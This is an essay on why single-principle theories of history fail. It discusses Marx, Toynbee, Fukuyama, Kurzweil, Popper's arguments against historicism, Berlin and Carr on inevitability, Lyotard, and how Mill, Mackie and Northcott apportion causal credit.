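# Single-principle theories of history and the future, and why they tend to fail

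## What single-principle theories of history claim

A single-principle theory of history derives most of the human past, and usually the future too, from one mechanism or law. Karl Marx started from the way people produce what they live on. The British historian Arnold Toynbee explained the rise and fall of civilisations by the challenges they meet, and the French critic René Girard explained religion and social order by imitation. More recently, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued that history leads to liberal democracy, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil based his account on accelerating technology. Philosophers call much of this work "speculative" or "substantive" philosophy of history, the search for a direction, structure or meaning in history as a whole. They distinguish it from "critical" or "analytical" philosophy of history, the study of how historians come to know and explain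 the past.

Many single-principle theories are also totalising, meaning that they are meant to explain everything important in their field. In a theory with both properties, religion, war, law and art are all effects of the same cause. A theory can also have one property without the other. An economist might trace most long-run growth to one cause and have no opinion about art, and a totalising theory could in principle rely on several mechanisms.

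### The three parts of such a theory

A typical single-principle theory combines a claim about human nature, a mechanism that drives the past and a projection of the future. Giambattista Vico's *New Science* (1725) shows how these depend on one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of History* explains that Vico took human nature to be uniform across all historical settings. In his account, people therefore respond in the same way to the recurring problems civilisations face, so each civilisation goes through the same stages of law, commerce and government. Anyone who knows the stages and which one a society has reached can then work out what comes next.

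These theories depend on human nature being constant. Johann Gottfried Herder denied this in 1791, arguing that human nature is a product of history and that people act differently in different periods. If Herder was right, a mechanism inferred from one period may stop working in the next, and projections based on it would then fail.

Marx's 1859 preface to *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy* contains all three parts within a few paragraphs: social existence determines consciousness, conflict between productive forces and property relations brings on revolutions, and capitalism is the last society with this kind of antagonism. Fukuyama's *The End of History and the Last Man* (1992) starts from a different view of people, that they want recognition of their dignity as well as goods. The table outlines the five theories.

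| Theorist | Human nature | What drives the past | Where it leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marx | People must produce to live, and their ideas follow from how they do it | Productive forces outgrow property relations; classes fight over the result | A society without classes |
| Toynbee | People create under pressure, and most follow a creative minority | Civilisations grow by answering challenges and break down when they stop | The West faces the same test and may fail it |
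| Girard | People copy one another's desires | Copied desires breed rivalry, which communities end by uniting against a scapegoat | Scapegoating loses its power; people renounce rivalry or violence escalates |
| Fukuyama | People want prosperity and recognition | Science pushes societies towards capitalism; the struggle for recognition pushes them towards democracy | Liberal democracy as the final form of government |
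| Kurzweil | People extend their own intelligence with tools | Each generation of technology speeds up the next | Human and machine intelligence merge |

Fukuyama's theory fits the "single-principle" label only loosely because, as he acknowledges, it has two mechanisms. He first tried to explain the direction of history by natural science and the economic growth it makes possible. He found that this could not account for democracy, because Meiji Japan, Bismarck's Germany and Singapore all combined advanced capitalism with authoritarian rule, so he added the desire for recognition.

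It fits Forrester (2019), in *Philosophy of History*, much better. Forrester objects that Marx, the sociologist Émile Durkheim and several later theorists never name an ultimate cause. Marx, for example, explains changes in property relations by changes in productive forces, but does not explain what changes the productive forces. Forrester's answer, taken from John Stuart Mill, is the growth of human knowledge. But Forrester also faults Mill for not asking what makes knowledge grow, or why it has to arrive in a particular order. One can ask what drives any proposed ultimate cause, so where the chain of explanation stops is partly the theorist's choice.

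### Four claims that people run together

"History is the history of class struggle" could mean that class struggle is the only cause of historical change, or that it is the strongest cause. It could also mean that all history follows one pattern, or that history has one end point. If class struggle is the only cause, it is also the strongest, but otherwise none of these claims implies another.

A monocausal explanation attributes an outcome to one cause, or treats all other causes as negligible. The claim that a factor is the only cause is monocausal by definition. The claim that it is the strongest cause allows for others, but becomes monocausal in practice when a writer calls the factor decisive and never mentions the rest. The claims that history follows a pattern or has an end point are compatible with any number of causes.

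In *Engels to J. Bloch*, a letter of 1890, Marx's collaborator Friedrich Engels wrote that production is the "ultimately determining element in history" and that neither he nor Marx had ever claimed more than this. Anyone who called it the only determining element turned the theory into a "meaningless, abstract, senseless phrase". He argued that politics, law, philosophy and religion also affect events and often determine the form a struggle takes. His example was Brandenburg, one of many small states in northern Germany. He thought it pedantic to claim that economic necessity had singled out Brandenburg to become a great power, when its possession of Prussia had entangled it with Poland and so with international politics. He admitted that he and Marx were partly to blame for the misreading, because in arguing with opponents they had stressed the main principle and neglected the rest.

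So a critic who shows that religion or diplomacy mattered to the rise of Prussia has refuted the claim that economics is the only cause, but not Engels's claim. Engels held that the economic movement "finally asserts itself as necessary" through a host of accidents. But his letter contains no rule for telling when it has done so, or how long one should wait.

Marx himself rejected the claim that every society follows one pattern. His 1859 preface lists the Asiatic, ancient, feudal and modern bourgeois modes of production as epochs of progress, and many readers thought every society had to pass through them in order. But in *Letter from Marx to Editor of the Otecestvenniye Zapisky*, an 1877 reply to a Russian critic, Marx protested that his account of the origins of capitalism covered only Western Europe. His counterexample was ancient Rome, where similar events in different surroundings led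 to a quite different result. Free peasants there lost their land while others accumulated large estates and money capital, which is how Marx thought capitalism began in England. But the dispossessed Romans became an idle mob, and the economy that grew up beside them depended on slaves.

Evidence that some society skipped feudalism therefore counts against the ladder of stages but not against the view Marx held in 1877. He did keep the end point, repeating in the same letter that capitalist property "cannot do other than transform itself into social property".

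Other writers combine the claims differently. Cyclical theories such as Vico's describe a pattern with no final state. Fukuyama describes a final state but attributes it to two causes. In a 1784 essay, Immanuel Kant described an end point, a worldwide civic order under law. He did not predict that anyone would reach it, and argued only that the course of history permits us to hope for it.

Critics can overlook these differences as easily as the theorists' followers do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Vico, Toynbee and the German writer Oswald Spengler "mono-causal", since each singles out one factor as the driver of history. It then objects that the last three thousand years show many pathways and offer little support for one fixed process of development. Those many pathways are good evidence against a single pattern but weaker evidence against a single cause, because one cause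 can lead to different outcomes in societies that differ to begin with. To refute the causal claim, a critic has to show that some other factor made a difference.

### Words for how causes combine

Much of the argument over these theories turns on a few ideas about causes, and the examples above already contain most of them.

An outcome is contingent when it depends on particular earlier events that could easily have gone differently. Brandenburg inherited the duchy of Prussia in 1618 because the last duke left no surviving son. If a son had survived him, another state might have become the great power of northern Germany, or none might have. A defender of general laws can reply that some state would have filled the role anyway. The reply may be right, but it has to be argued case by case, because which state rises can be contingent even if the rise of some state is necessary.

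Marx's example of the Roman peasants illustrates interaction, in which the effect of one cause depends on the level of another. Dispossession led to a slave economy in Rome but to wage labour elsewhere, so it has no single general effect. Equifinality means that different combinations of causes lead to the same outcome. Fukuyama points out that stable democracy appeared before industrialisation in the United States but after it elsewhere.

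Most historical causes are what the philosopher J. L. Mackie called INUS conditions. An INUS condition is a necessary part of a combination of conditions that is sufficient for the outcome, though other combinations would also have been sufficient. For example, a short circuit burns down a house only if there is something flammable nearby and nobody puts the fire out. The short circuit is a necessary part of this combination, but an arsonist could have burned the house down without it. Calling the short circuit "the cause" of the fire is natural and useful, but it leaves out most of the conditions the fire required.

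### The rise of speculative philosophy of history and its loss of favour

The ambition to explain all of history has religious origins. Another encyclopedia article, also called *Philosophy of History*, begins with Augustine, who had to explain why God let barbarians attack a Christian Rome and answered that the purpose of history lies outside time. Enlightenment writers placed that purpose within history. They expected emancipation instead of salvation, and thought human reason would bring it about. Voltaire introduced the phrase "philosophy of history" in the 1760s.

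G. W. F. Hegel's lectures of the 1820s became the model for both admirers and opponents. Hegel described history as the progress of freedom. He held that one person was free in the ancient "oriental" world, some were free in Greece and Rome, and people in modern Europe came to understand that all are free. In his account, individuals pursue their own passions and unknowingly serve reason's ends. Marx kept the idea that history moves through struggle in a definite direction, but replaced spirit with production as the driving force. Auguste Comte, the French founder of positivism, wanted laws of society to match the laws of physics, and held that human thought passes through theological, metaphysical and scientific stages in turn. Positivists in this tradition treated history as the application of social laws to the past.

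Academic philosophers had largely lost patience with the genre before the Second World War. They mostly ignored Spengler and Toynbee, although the popular press reviewed them. After 1945 the attacks became systematic. Karl Löwith argued in 1949 that the classical theories were secular versions of the Christian story of salvation. Karl Popper attacked historicism, his term for the view that social science should find laws of historical development and use them to predict the future, and linked it to totalitarian politics. Analytic philosophers turned to studying historical explanation instead. Later Jean-François Lyotard was similarly suspicious of every metanarrative, his word for an overarching story that gives all other knowledge and events their meaning.

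Social scientists had meanwhile found a more modest programme in middle-range theory, the sociologist Robert Merton's term for testable theory about a limited class of social phenomena. In 1953, Isaiah Berlin called thinkers who apply one big idea to everything hedgehogs, and those who combine many partial ideas foxes.

This loss of favour is weaker evidence against the theories than it may seem. Kuukkanen notes in *Philosophy of History and Historiography* that "speculative" was often a term of abuse, and that the category partly reflects how disciplines defined their boundaries. It includes metaphysical systems, theology and large empirical surveys, which have little in common except their scale. An objection to deducing history from the nature of reason applies to some of Hegel's work but hardly to that of Toynbee, who compared civilisations. Kuukkanen also dates a moderate revival of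 the genre, at least in popular culture, to Fukuyama's book, with Yuval Noah Harari's *Sapiens* (2014) as a later landmark.

### What it means for a theory of history to fail

The simplest way a single-principle theory of history can fail is by being false. One well-documented society that never passed through feudalism is enough to refute the claim that every society does. Testing a claim about a tendency takes more than one case, which is partly why researchers have built Seshat, a databank of coded facts about past societies, to test theories of history statistically.

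Some theories never risk refutation, because their defenders can reconcile them with anything that happens. When Fukuyama's first article on the end of history came out in 1989, critics cited the massacre at Tiananmen Square and, soon after, Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. Fukuyama replied, fairly enough, that he had never predicted an end to events, only to the development of basic principles of government. But he also allowed that some countries might never achieve stable democracy and that others might lapse into theocracy or military dictatorship. Kuukkanen observes that one can read the rise of authoritarian China and of populism either as evidence against the thesis or as mere setbacks. Unless its defenders say in advance how many setbacks would refute it, or how long they would have to last, the thesis is untestable. A related worry is accommodation, the fitting of a theory to facts already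 known. A theorist who knows the history can usually do this, so a good fit with the past is weaker evidence for a theory than a successful prediction of something new.

A theory can also be true and testable but uninformative. Economic conditions surely limit what governments can do, but knowing this does not help explain why Brandenburg rose and its neighbours did not. Critics raised the same problem after Carl Hempel proposed in 1942 that historical explanations rely on general laws. They argued that the laws on offer were either too general to explain much or too specific to count as laws. Theorists of history often accommodate exceptions by generalising, which makes their theories harder to refute but less informative about any particular case.

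Finally, a theory can be right about the past and still predict poorly, because a mechanism that drove earlier centuries can weaken or meet a new obstacle. A crude trend line, meanwhile, may forecast well for decades with no understanding of the causes. Whether poor forecasts matter depends on what the theorist set out to do. Hegel thought that philosophy understands an age only when the age is nearly over, which he expressed by saying that the owl of Minerva flies at dusk, so a missed forecast would not have troubled him much. Kurzweil puts dates on his predictions, so a missed one counts against him.

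## Philosophical arguments about laws of history and prediction

Karl Popper believed he could prove by logic alone that nobody can predict the future course of history. He made the case in *The Poverty of Historicism*, published as journal articles in 1944 and 1945 and as a book in 1957. In the articles he argued only that historicism was a poor method, but in the book's preface he wrote that he could now refute it. Other writers use the word for quite different views. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicism* (2021) notes that it sometimes means the rejection of linear progress, which Popper's arguments do not address.

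### The argument from the growth of knowledge

Popper's refutation has five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theory of historical development that supports predictions as theoretical physics does.
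5. So the main aim of historicism is misconceived.

The first premise is hard to deny. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, gives the example of antibiotics, which had an enormous effect on history that nobody could have foreseen. Even Rozov (1997), a Russian philosopher who defends general theories of history, extends the premise, pointing out that new religious, legal and moral ideas also shape events and are just as hard to predict.

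Popper defended the second premise by saying that we cannot know today what we shall discover only tomorrow, since anyone who could describe a future discovery in full would already have made it. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that this is true only because of how Popper defines future knowledge. It compares him to a professor who tells a class that they will not know some of the answers in an exam, because nobody can know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to. The professor's reason is a tautology and leaves open whether the exam contains any such questions, just as Popper's definition leaves open whether anyone will discover anything new. The article's author thinks new discoveries are likely, since the past is full of discoveries that nobody anticipated, but that is a generalisation from experience rather than the proof from logic that Popper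 had promised.

Popper published a longer proof in *The Open Universe* in 1982. He argued that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results, because it would finish the calculation only after the results had arrived. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he drew the same conclusion about whole societies. But even if the proof is sound, it leaves room for rough predictions. An astronomer can be confident that next year's surveys will find comets without knowing which ones. Some people predicted television at the start of the twentieth century, though they didn't know how to build it.

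### Detail and broad features

Together, the two premises imply only that nobody can predict the parts of history that depend on new knowledge. In *Can we predict the future course of history?*, the blogger naimisha_forest quotes a passage from the same preface in which Popper admits this, limiting his refutation to developments that growing knowledge may influence. Popper added that economists could still test their theories by predicting what would happen under stated conditions. The blogger infers that Popper's argument need not rule out work such as Peter Turchin's, which tests mathematical models of social change against historical data.

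Critics have used this gap to defend broad predictions. Taylor, in *Flogging a Straw Man*, accepts that nobody can know the exact future state of a society, but thinks there might still be general patterns of development, like the stages in an organism's life. The Mises Wire article adds that a Marxist could accept Popper's whole argument and still maintain that capitalism is doomed, because knowing one thing about the future doesn't require knowing everything about it. According to Jordan's *Philosophy and Ideology* (1963), the Soviet theorist Nikolai Bukharin similarly held that Marxists could predict the direction of social change but not its timing.

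Whether this defence works depends on how much new knowledge can change the predicted feature. Without immigration, for example, the number of people over sixty in a country thirty years from now cannot exceed the number over thirty today, whatever doctors discover. New knowledge can change the food supply much more. Thomas Malthus predicted that population growth would lead to mass starvation, and McDonough attributes the failure of this prediction to advances in farming and birth control that Malthus could not have known about.

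McDonough thinks Marx's predictions failed for the same reason, and that Marx's own books contributed to the failure. Capitalists could read about the weaknesses of capitalism and change their practices to avoid a revolution. Bismarck's social insurance laws of the 1880s are a plausible example, since he hoped they would draw German workers away from the socialists.

Popper's argument counts most heavily against theories whose mechanism depends on technology or ideas, as many single-principle theories do. It applies to Marx's theory because his productive forces consist partly of technical knowledge. Kurzweil has a better reply than Marx, because he can say that he forecasts how fast computing improves, which does not require knowing what the inventions will be. Popper's logic does not rule out such a forecast, but it also gives no reason to expect the rate of improvement to continue.

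McDonough also argues that Popper's argument does not apply to Spengler, because its second premise is about scientific prediction and Spengler claimed to grasp the destiny of the West by an intuitive feeling for life. This seems too generous to Spengler. An unforeseen discovery or invention could prove a prophecy of decline wrong even if the prophecy came from intuition.

Rozov proposes that theorists state the limits within which a trend or law holds, which he calls its "framework of feasibility". A forecast then assumes that no discovery or change in values will push society outside those limits. If this assumption looks unsafe, the forecaster can widen the limits and accept a less precise forecast. This is sensible, but Rozov thereby concedes most of what Popper wanted. Nobody can know scientifically that the assumption will hold, so the forecast is conditional, and Popper never objected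 to conditional forecasts.

### Eclipses, trends and limited laws

Popper thought historicists had misunderstood why astronomers predict so well. Scientific predictions are typically conditional: if one thing happens, another will follow. Astronomers can turn such predictions into an unconditional forecast of an eclipse only because the solar system is isolated, stable and repetitive. Human societies have none of these properties. Popper concluded that our ability to predict eclipses is no valid reason for expecting to predict revolutions (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

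Understanding Society's *revisiting popper* (2009) supports this with the example of a young planetary system full of debris. Physicists know which forces act on the debris, but according to the post they cannot predict the system's course even roughly. Gravity dominates such a system, so it is about as close as nature comes to a history with one cause. Even a correct single-principle theory might therefore be useless for prediction. But the post probably overstates how unpredictable these systems are. A reader commented that simulations can predict them reliably, much as climate models predict the climate. Astronomers can also predict that most of the debris will eventually clear, but not where each piece will end up.

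Popper's distinction between trends and laws is perhaps his most useful contribution. A law is universal, so a certain result follows whenever certain conditions hold. A trend is only a movement in one direction at a particular time and place. It depends on conditions that may change, and Popper warned that a trend that had lasted for centuries could reverse within a decade. To predict that a trend will continue, a theorist has to know what conditions sustain it and have some reason to think they will last. Rozov agrees completely and treats the point as a rule for how not to construct a theory of history.

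It is less clear that Marx broke this rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hudelson argued in 1980 that Marx had not confused trends with laws, and that Popper had not shown laws of social development to be impossible. Taylor also defends Marx, arguing that his "inexorable" laws describe what competition would do in a model of pure capitalism, where nothing interfered. Marx did not extend them to the whole of history, as his 1877 letter to the Russian journal confirms. Taylor concedes that Marx underestimated how far accidents could interfere with the model. A Marxist who predicts the end of capitalism still has to show that actual capitalism resembles the model closely enough.

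Popper objected to explaining historical trends by laws that hold only in one period, because he thought scientific laws have to hold everywhere and at all times. Rozov replies that natural scientists routinely use limited laws. For example, light spreads differently through ice, water and vapour, so the laws that describe it change when the ice melts. Popper could answer that universal laws of optics explain all three cases. Rozov accepts this in principle but points out that scientists do not in practice deduce everything from the most universal laws. He still requires a more general model to explain how a society moves from one set of limited laws to another.

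Popper also argued that no law could explain a long chain of historical events, because each link depends on a new combination of laws and circumstances. Rozov admits that no single law can, but he thinks that "stable constellations" of limited laws, which repeatedly act together, can explain typical chains. These would resemble Merton's middle-range theories. His main example is the work of the sociologist Randall Collins, who explained long cycles of expansion and contraction in Chinese, European and Russian geopolitics by the repeated action of a few fairly simple laws.

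Laws of history need not be trivial, although Popper feared they would be. Popper explained the partition of Poland in 1772 by the rule that, other things being equal, a larger army wins. Rozov asks why great powers sometimes divide up weak states and sometimes protect their independence, a question that common sense does not answer.

Rozov's reply shows that Popper did not rule out laws of history, which makes general theories of history defensible again. It does not help single-principle theories, however. Rozov wants historians to stop looking for one theory of world history and build many connected theories instead. His argument does not identify any laws of history, and he admits that the field has few verified and widely accepted results.

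### Can anyone test a law on one history?

Scientists test a law on new cases, but human history as a whole has happened only once. Popper compared someone who tries to infer history's law of development with someone who has watched a single caterpillar grow. However carefully they watch it, they will not learn that it will become a butterfly, because people can predict that only if they have seen other caterpillars.

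The strength of this argument depends on what the theory is about. Hegel described one process, the progress of freedom through world history, and there is no second world on which to test it. Kurzweil's theory of accelerating technology has the same problem. Toynbee, by contrast, compared many civilisations, and a theory of revolutions can draw on dozens of revolutions. Eurasia and the Americas had almost no contact for more than ten thousand years, which gives researchers something close to two separate histories to compare.

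Popper anticipated this reply and warned that theorists can find the repetition they need by choosing cases that show it. He accused Toynbee of counting as civilisations only those societies that fitted Toynbee's belief in life cycles. The warning is fair, and researchers can meet it by settling their definitions before they look at the results.

The Marxist writer Novack points out in *Understanding History* that Popper also rejected the idea of a law of evolution for plants and animals. Taylor defends Marx by comparing his theory with biology. Biologists cannot predict which species will exist in ten million years, but they can explain how existing species arose. Marx's theory might likewise explain past societies by every society's need to exchange materials with its environment, without predicting the next society. Such a theory would avoid most of Popper's objections, but it would lack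 the predictions that made single-principle theories so attractive.

### Describing a whole society

Popper's remaining argument concerns social wholes. A "whole" can mean all of a thing's properties and relations, or it can mean certain properties that make the thing an organised structure instead of a heap. Popper thought nobody could study a society in the first sense, because its properties are endless and every description selects some of them. He concluded that there is no history of mankind, only many histories of different aspects of human life. He used similar reasoning against planners who wanted to remake a whole society at once, and preferred to change one thing at a time so that people could notice and correct mistakes.

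Taylor replies that all scientific understanding involves abstraction. Physicists ignore most of a planet's properties when they calculate its orbit, and this does not make astronomy impossible. Popper, as Rozov notes, did not object to wholes in the selective sense, so the two sides are closer than they appear. Popper's argument allows a theorist to select economic production and ask how much it explains. It does count against totalising theories, because a theorist who has left out most of a society cannot assume that everything left out was unimportant.

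In 1978 the philosopher Peter Urbach argued in "Is Any of Popper's Arguments against Historicism Valid?" that none was. He was right if a valid argument has to exclude every possible law of historical development. But theorists who say that society must reach a certain state whatever people learn in the meantime still have no good answer to Popper's argument from the growth of knowledge. Popper's distinction between trends and laws is also still a reason to distrust extrapolation.

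### Inevitability and responsibility

Isaiah Berlin argued from morality in "Historical Inevitability", a lecture he gave in London in 1953. People who blame Hitler or Stalin for their massacres assume that these men could have acted otherwise. If impersonal forces determine everything, nobody could have acted otherwise, and blaming a tyrant makes no more sense than blaming an earthquake. Berlin argued that determinists go on praising and blaming like everyone else, and that anyone who took determinism seriously would have to abandon much of our ordinary language about people. He did not claim to have proved determinism false.

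If Berlin is right, belief in inevitability conflicts with belief in responsibility, but that alone is no reason to give up one rather than the other. Compatibilists deny that the two conflict. They hold that people are responsible for actions that result from their own reasons and character, even if earlier causes shaped both. Berlin regarded this as an evasion.

His argument also applies only to theories that fix what each person does. A theory about large groups can leave individuals free. For example, the number of road deaths in a country often changes little from year to year, but this does not force any particular driver to crash.

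Berlin's other objection was that grand patterns in history are not empirical findings. In his view, people who believe that history has a purpose do not infer this from documents. They use the belief to arrange whatever documents they find, so no discovery could count against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on the philosophy of history makes a related point. We can ask what a person's actions mean because people mean things by what they do. But no "super-agent" lies behind the French Revolution, so it is a mistake to look for the meaning of the Terror in the same way. Both objections apply to Hegel's view that reason achieves its ends through individuals who are unaware of it. They apply much less to causal theories, because someone can argue that growing productive forces upset property relations without assuming that history has a purpose.

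E. H. Carr, a historian of Soviet Russia, answered Berlin in *What Is History?* (1961). Carr took determinism to mean simply that every event has causes and could have turned out differently only if some cause had been different. He thought everyone reasons this way in daily life. If Smith, who is normally friendly, replies to a greeting with abuse, we look for a cause, such as trouble at home. We do not treat the outburst as proof of Smith's free will or conclude that Smith is responsible for nothing. Carr concluded that all human actions are both free and determined, depending on how one looks at them.

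Carr was willing to do without the word "inevitable", which he thought historians used loosely for outcomes they had very strong reasons to expect. He also noticed that readers complained when a historian treated the Russian Revolution as a closed question, because many of them remembered when other outcomes were still possible and wished one of them had happened. They seldom complained when a historian treated the Norman Conquest the same way.

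Carr defends the search for causes well, but his defence does not support single-principle theories. The duke whose death in 1618 brought Prussia to Brandenburg left no surviving son, and this had causes that no theory of history includes. One can believe that every event has causes and still doubt that they are mostly of one kind, or that anyone could have predicted the result.

Popper shared Berlin's worry that belief in a fixed course of history excuses people from acting. Rozov agrees that fatalism is harmful but does not think this is a reason to stop studying trends. People who know about a trend can decide to stop it if they do not mistake it for a law. Rozov's example is air pollution in Tokyo, which was growing at an alarming rate until the city reversed the trend by raising penalties on polluters every year and investing in cleaner technology.

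### Lyotard's distrust of metanarratives

Jean-François Lyotard wrote *The Postmodern Condition* (1979) as a report on knowledge for the government of Quebec. He defined the postmodern, "simplifying to the extreme", as incredulity toward metanarratives, particularly the story that knowledge gradually becomes a unified whole, as in Hegel, and the story that knowledge sets humanity free. Modern institutions had relied on these stories to justify science and education. Lyotard thought that scientists had undermined them by demanding proof of everything, a standard the stories could not meet. He added that statements of fact cannot by themselves establish what people ought to do, so science could not replace the stories as a justification for politics.

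A common objection is that Lyotard's account is itself a metanarrative. He describes a long development in which great narratives arise, lose their authority and give way to many small ones, which gives modern history a direction. If we should distrust all such narratives, we should distrust his too. Lyotard raised the problem himself in *The Differend* (1983), where he asked whether "we" were not telling the great narrative of the end of great narratives.

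Lyotard's defenders can answer that he was describing a loss of belief in the most developed societies of the late twentieth century, not proposing a law of history. This avoids the contradiction but weakens his attack on Marx and Hegel, because people can stop believing a theory that is true. If his defenders add that every overarching account of history must be false or oppressive, they regain an argument against Marx and Hegel, but they must then defend an overarching claim of their own.

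In *The Postmodern Explained to Children* (1986), Lyotard used historical events as reasons for rejecting particular metanarratives. He thought that Auschwitz refuted Hegel's doctrine that the real is rational. He cited the workers' uprisings against communist governments in Berlin in 1953, Budapest in 1956 and Poland in 1980 as evidence against historical materialism. Marxists can dispute what those uprisings prove, for example by denying that the governments were socialist. To settle the dispute, both sides would have to say what their theories imply and compare that with what happened.

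### What argument alone can settle

Analytic philosophers often criticised speculative history because, they argued, reasoning alone cannot give substantive knowledge of events, classes or empires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a general view in the analytic tradition. On this view, Hegel could not learn the course of history by reflecting on reason. The same limit applies to critics of such theories, so Popper could not learn just by reflecting on prediction that class conflict had little effect on history.

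Philosophical argument can show that some claims of inevitability are unjustified. For example, nobody could know scientifically that capitalism must give way to socialism whatever people discover and however they respond. These arguments don't rule out the more limited claim that competition tends to concentrate ownership under certain conditions. That claim may be false, but only evidence about actual economies can show that it is.

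## Why "the main cause" is often undefined

Historians often agree on the causes of an event but disagree about which was the main one. A single-principle theory puts the same kind of cause first throughout history, so it must be right in every such dispute. Better evidence can settle some of these disputes. Others have no answer, either because the causes work together in a way that gives none of them a separate share of the effect, or because the historians have not said what they are comparing the event with.

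### Different routes to the same outcome

The same effect can have different causes on different occasions. In *A System of Logic*, Mill called this the plurality of causes. For example, many things can kill a person, so two deaths need not have the same cause.

Plurality of causes weakens a common argument from history, in which a theorist finds a tax crisis before each of many revolutions and concludes that tax crises cause revolutions. Mill's own example was a pair of great artists whose upbringings had only one circumstance in common. That circumstance might have had nothing to do with their greatness, since each could have become great for a different reason. A large and varied set of cases makes this less likely, but Mill thought people put too much trust in the number of cases. He held that one case without the suspected cause is worth more than any number of cases that repeat the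 same circumstances. Someone who lists a hundred civil wars that followed economic grievances may therefore learn less than someone who looks for a civil war without such grievances.

In *Causes and Conditions*, Mackie (1965) expressed the idea as a formula in which the outcome occurs if and only if either A and X are both present or Y is present. A is an INUS condition, like the short circuit that starts a house fire, and X and Y can each stand for a group of conditions.

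For example, suppose that a revolution breaks out when, and only when, a country has either a fiscal crisis and a split elite, or a lost war and a mutinous army. France in 1789 roughly fits the first combination and Germany in 1918 the second. None of the four factors is sufficient on its own. A united elite can agree on new taxes and survive a fiscal crisis, a solvent government can survive a split elite, a defeated government can survive if its army stays loyal, and a victorious one can put down a mutiny. None of the factors is necessary either, because each can be absent when the other combination is present. For instance, a government with sound finances can lose a war and then lose control of its troops.

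This is equifinality. *Partial Explanations in Social Science* (Northcott, 2012) gives a similar example from a real theory, the sociologist Barrington Moore's 1966 account of early modern democracy. In Moore's theory, democracy required a strong bourgeoisie and an aristocracy that was either weak or allied with the bourgeoisie. A strong bourgeoisie is necessary because it is part of both routes, but it cannot explain why some countries that had one did not become democracies. The theory explains those cases by the aristocracy.

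Different routes to the same outcome may share an underlying cause, so equifinality does not rule out a single cause of history. Mill recognised this in the case of heat, which friction, percussion and chemical action all produce. Scientists of his time had come to think that the ultimate source was the same in each case. But Mill held that until someone finds such a common element, we should treat the causes as distinct. A theorist who thinks that economics lies behind both routes to revolution therefore has to show how it does.

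Mackie also set out what people usually mean when they say that a factor caused a particular event. In the example, a fiscal crisis caused a revolution if the crisis happened, the elite was split, and the country did not have both a lost war and a mutinous army. If all four factors were present, the revolution would still have happened if any one of them had been missing, so none of them was the main cause in the sense of making the difference.

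### Causes that add and causes that multiply

Even when an outcome can come about in only one way, its causes may not have separate shares in it. Mill, in *Of the Composition of Causes*, distinguished two ways in which causes combine. If one force pushes an object north and another pushes it east, their joint effect is the sum of their separate effects, so the object ends up where it would have been if the forces had acted one after the other. Hydrogen and oxygen, by contrast, combine to form water, which has none of the distinctive properties of either gas. Mill thought addition was the general rule in nature and expected it to hold in social and political life too. He still thought history extremely difficult to analyse, because it has plurality of causes "in almost boundless excess" and their effects are hard to disentangle.

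When causes add, it makes sense to ask which contributed more. Sober (2010), in *Apportioning causal responsibility*, gives the example of a particle accelerated partly by gravity and partly by electricity. A physicist can calculate the gravitational force from the masses and the electrical force from the charges, then compare them. The biologist Richard Lewontin made the same point with two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can count how many each laid, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it makes no sense to ask how much of the wall each built.

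An arithmetic example shows what goes wrong. Suppose that the size of a state equals its economic surplus multiplied by the military threat it faces. A ruler without a surplus cannot pay soldiers or officials, and people without enemies have less reason to tolerate them. Statistical studies of past societies also point to agriculture and war as factors. If surplus rises from 1 to 3 and threat from 1 to 4, the size of the state rises from 1 to 12, an increase of 11.

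| How one assigns the credit | Surplus | Threat | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surplus changes first, then threat | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| Threat changes first, then surplus | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Average of the two orders | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| Loss of size if only this factor returned to 1 | 8 | 9 | 17 |

If surplus changes first, the state grows from 1 to 3, and the rise in threat then takes it from 3 to 12, so threat accounts for 9 of the 11 units of growth. If threat changes first, the state grows from 1 to 4, and threat accounts for only 3. A rise in surplus alone would have added 2 units, and a rise in threat alone 3. The other 6 come from the interaction, since they appear only when both factors rise, and they all count toward whichever factor changes second.

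If state size were instead the sum of surplus and threat, it would rise from 2 to 7. Surplus would contribute 2 units and threat 3, whichever changed first.

Knowing which factor changed first does not settle which mattered more. Suppose surplus rose a century before threat, and the state grew by 2 units in the first century and 9 in the second. The second century's growth was so large only because surplus was already high, so it does not show that threat mattered more. Averaging the two orders gives a single answer by splitting the 6 shared units equally. An equal split is reasonable, but nothing about the state makes it the correct one.

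Logarithms offer a better solution. Surplus tripled and threat quadrupled, which together made the state twelve times as large. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, and threat then accounts for about 56 per cent of the proportional growth, whichever factor changes first. Northcott notes that his measure of causal strength can be applied to logarithms when people care about ratios. So shares can sometimes be defined even when causes interact. But this method divides only proportional growth, so the original problem remains for anyone who wants to divide the increase of 11 units. The method also fails if some part of the state's size depends on neither factor.

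Northcott (2008), in *Weighted Explanations in History*, defines the strength of a cause as the effect with the cause minus the effect without it, with everything else held fixed. This gives the last row of the table. Without the rise in surplus, the state would have reached only 4, so surplus has a strength of 8. Without the rise in threat, it would have reached only 3, so threat has a strength of 9. The order no longer matters, but the strengths add up to 17, which is more than the whole increase.

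Northcott's historical example is the Nazis' rise to power. He supposes, for illustration, that mass unemployment, Hitler's charisma and widespread antisemitism together made a Nazi government 80 per cent likely. Without unemployment the probability would have been 10 per cent, without Hitler's charisma 20 per cent and without antisemitism 30 per cent. The three causes therefore have strengths of 70, 60 and 50 percentage points. Each accounts for more than half of the 80 per cent, so showing that most of the probability depended on unemployment does not show that the other two causes were minor.

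The physical size of a cause can also mislead us about its importance. Northcott assumes that neither the British nor the Prussians could have beaten Napoleon at Waterloo without the other. If so, each army made the whole difference between defeat and victory, and would have done so even if the British had outnumbered the Prussians ten to one.

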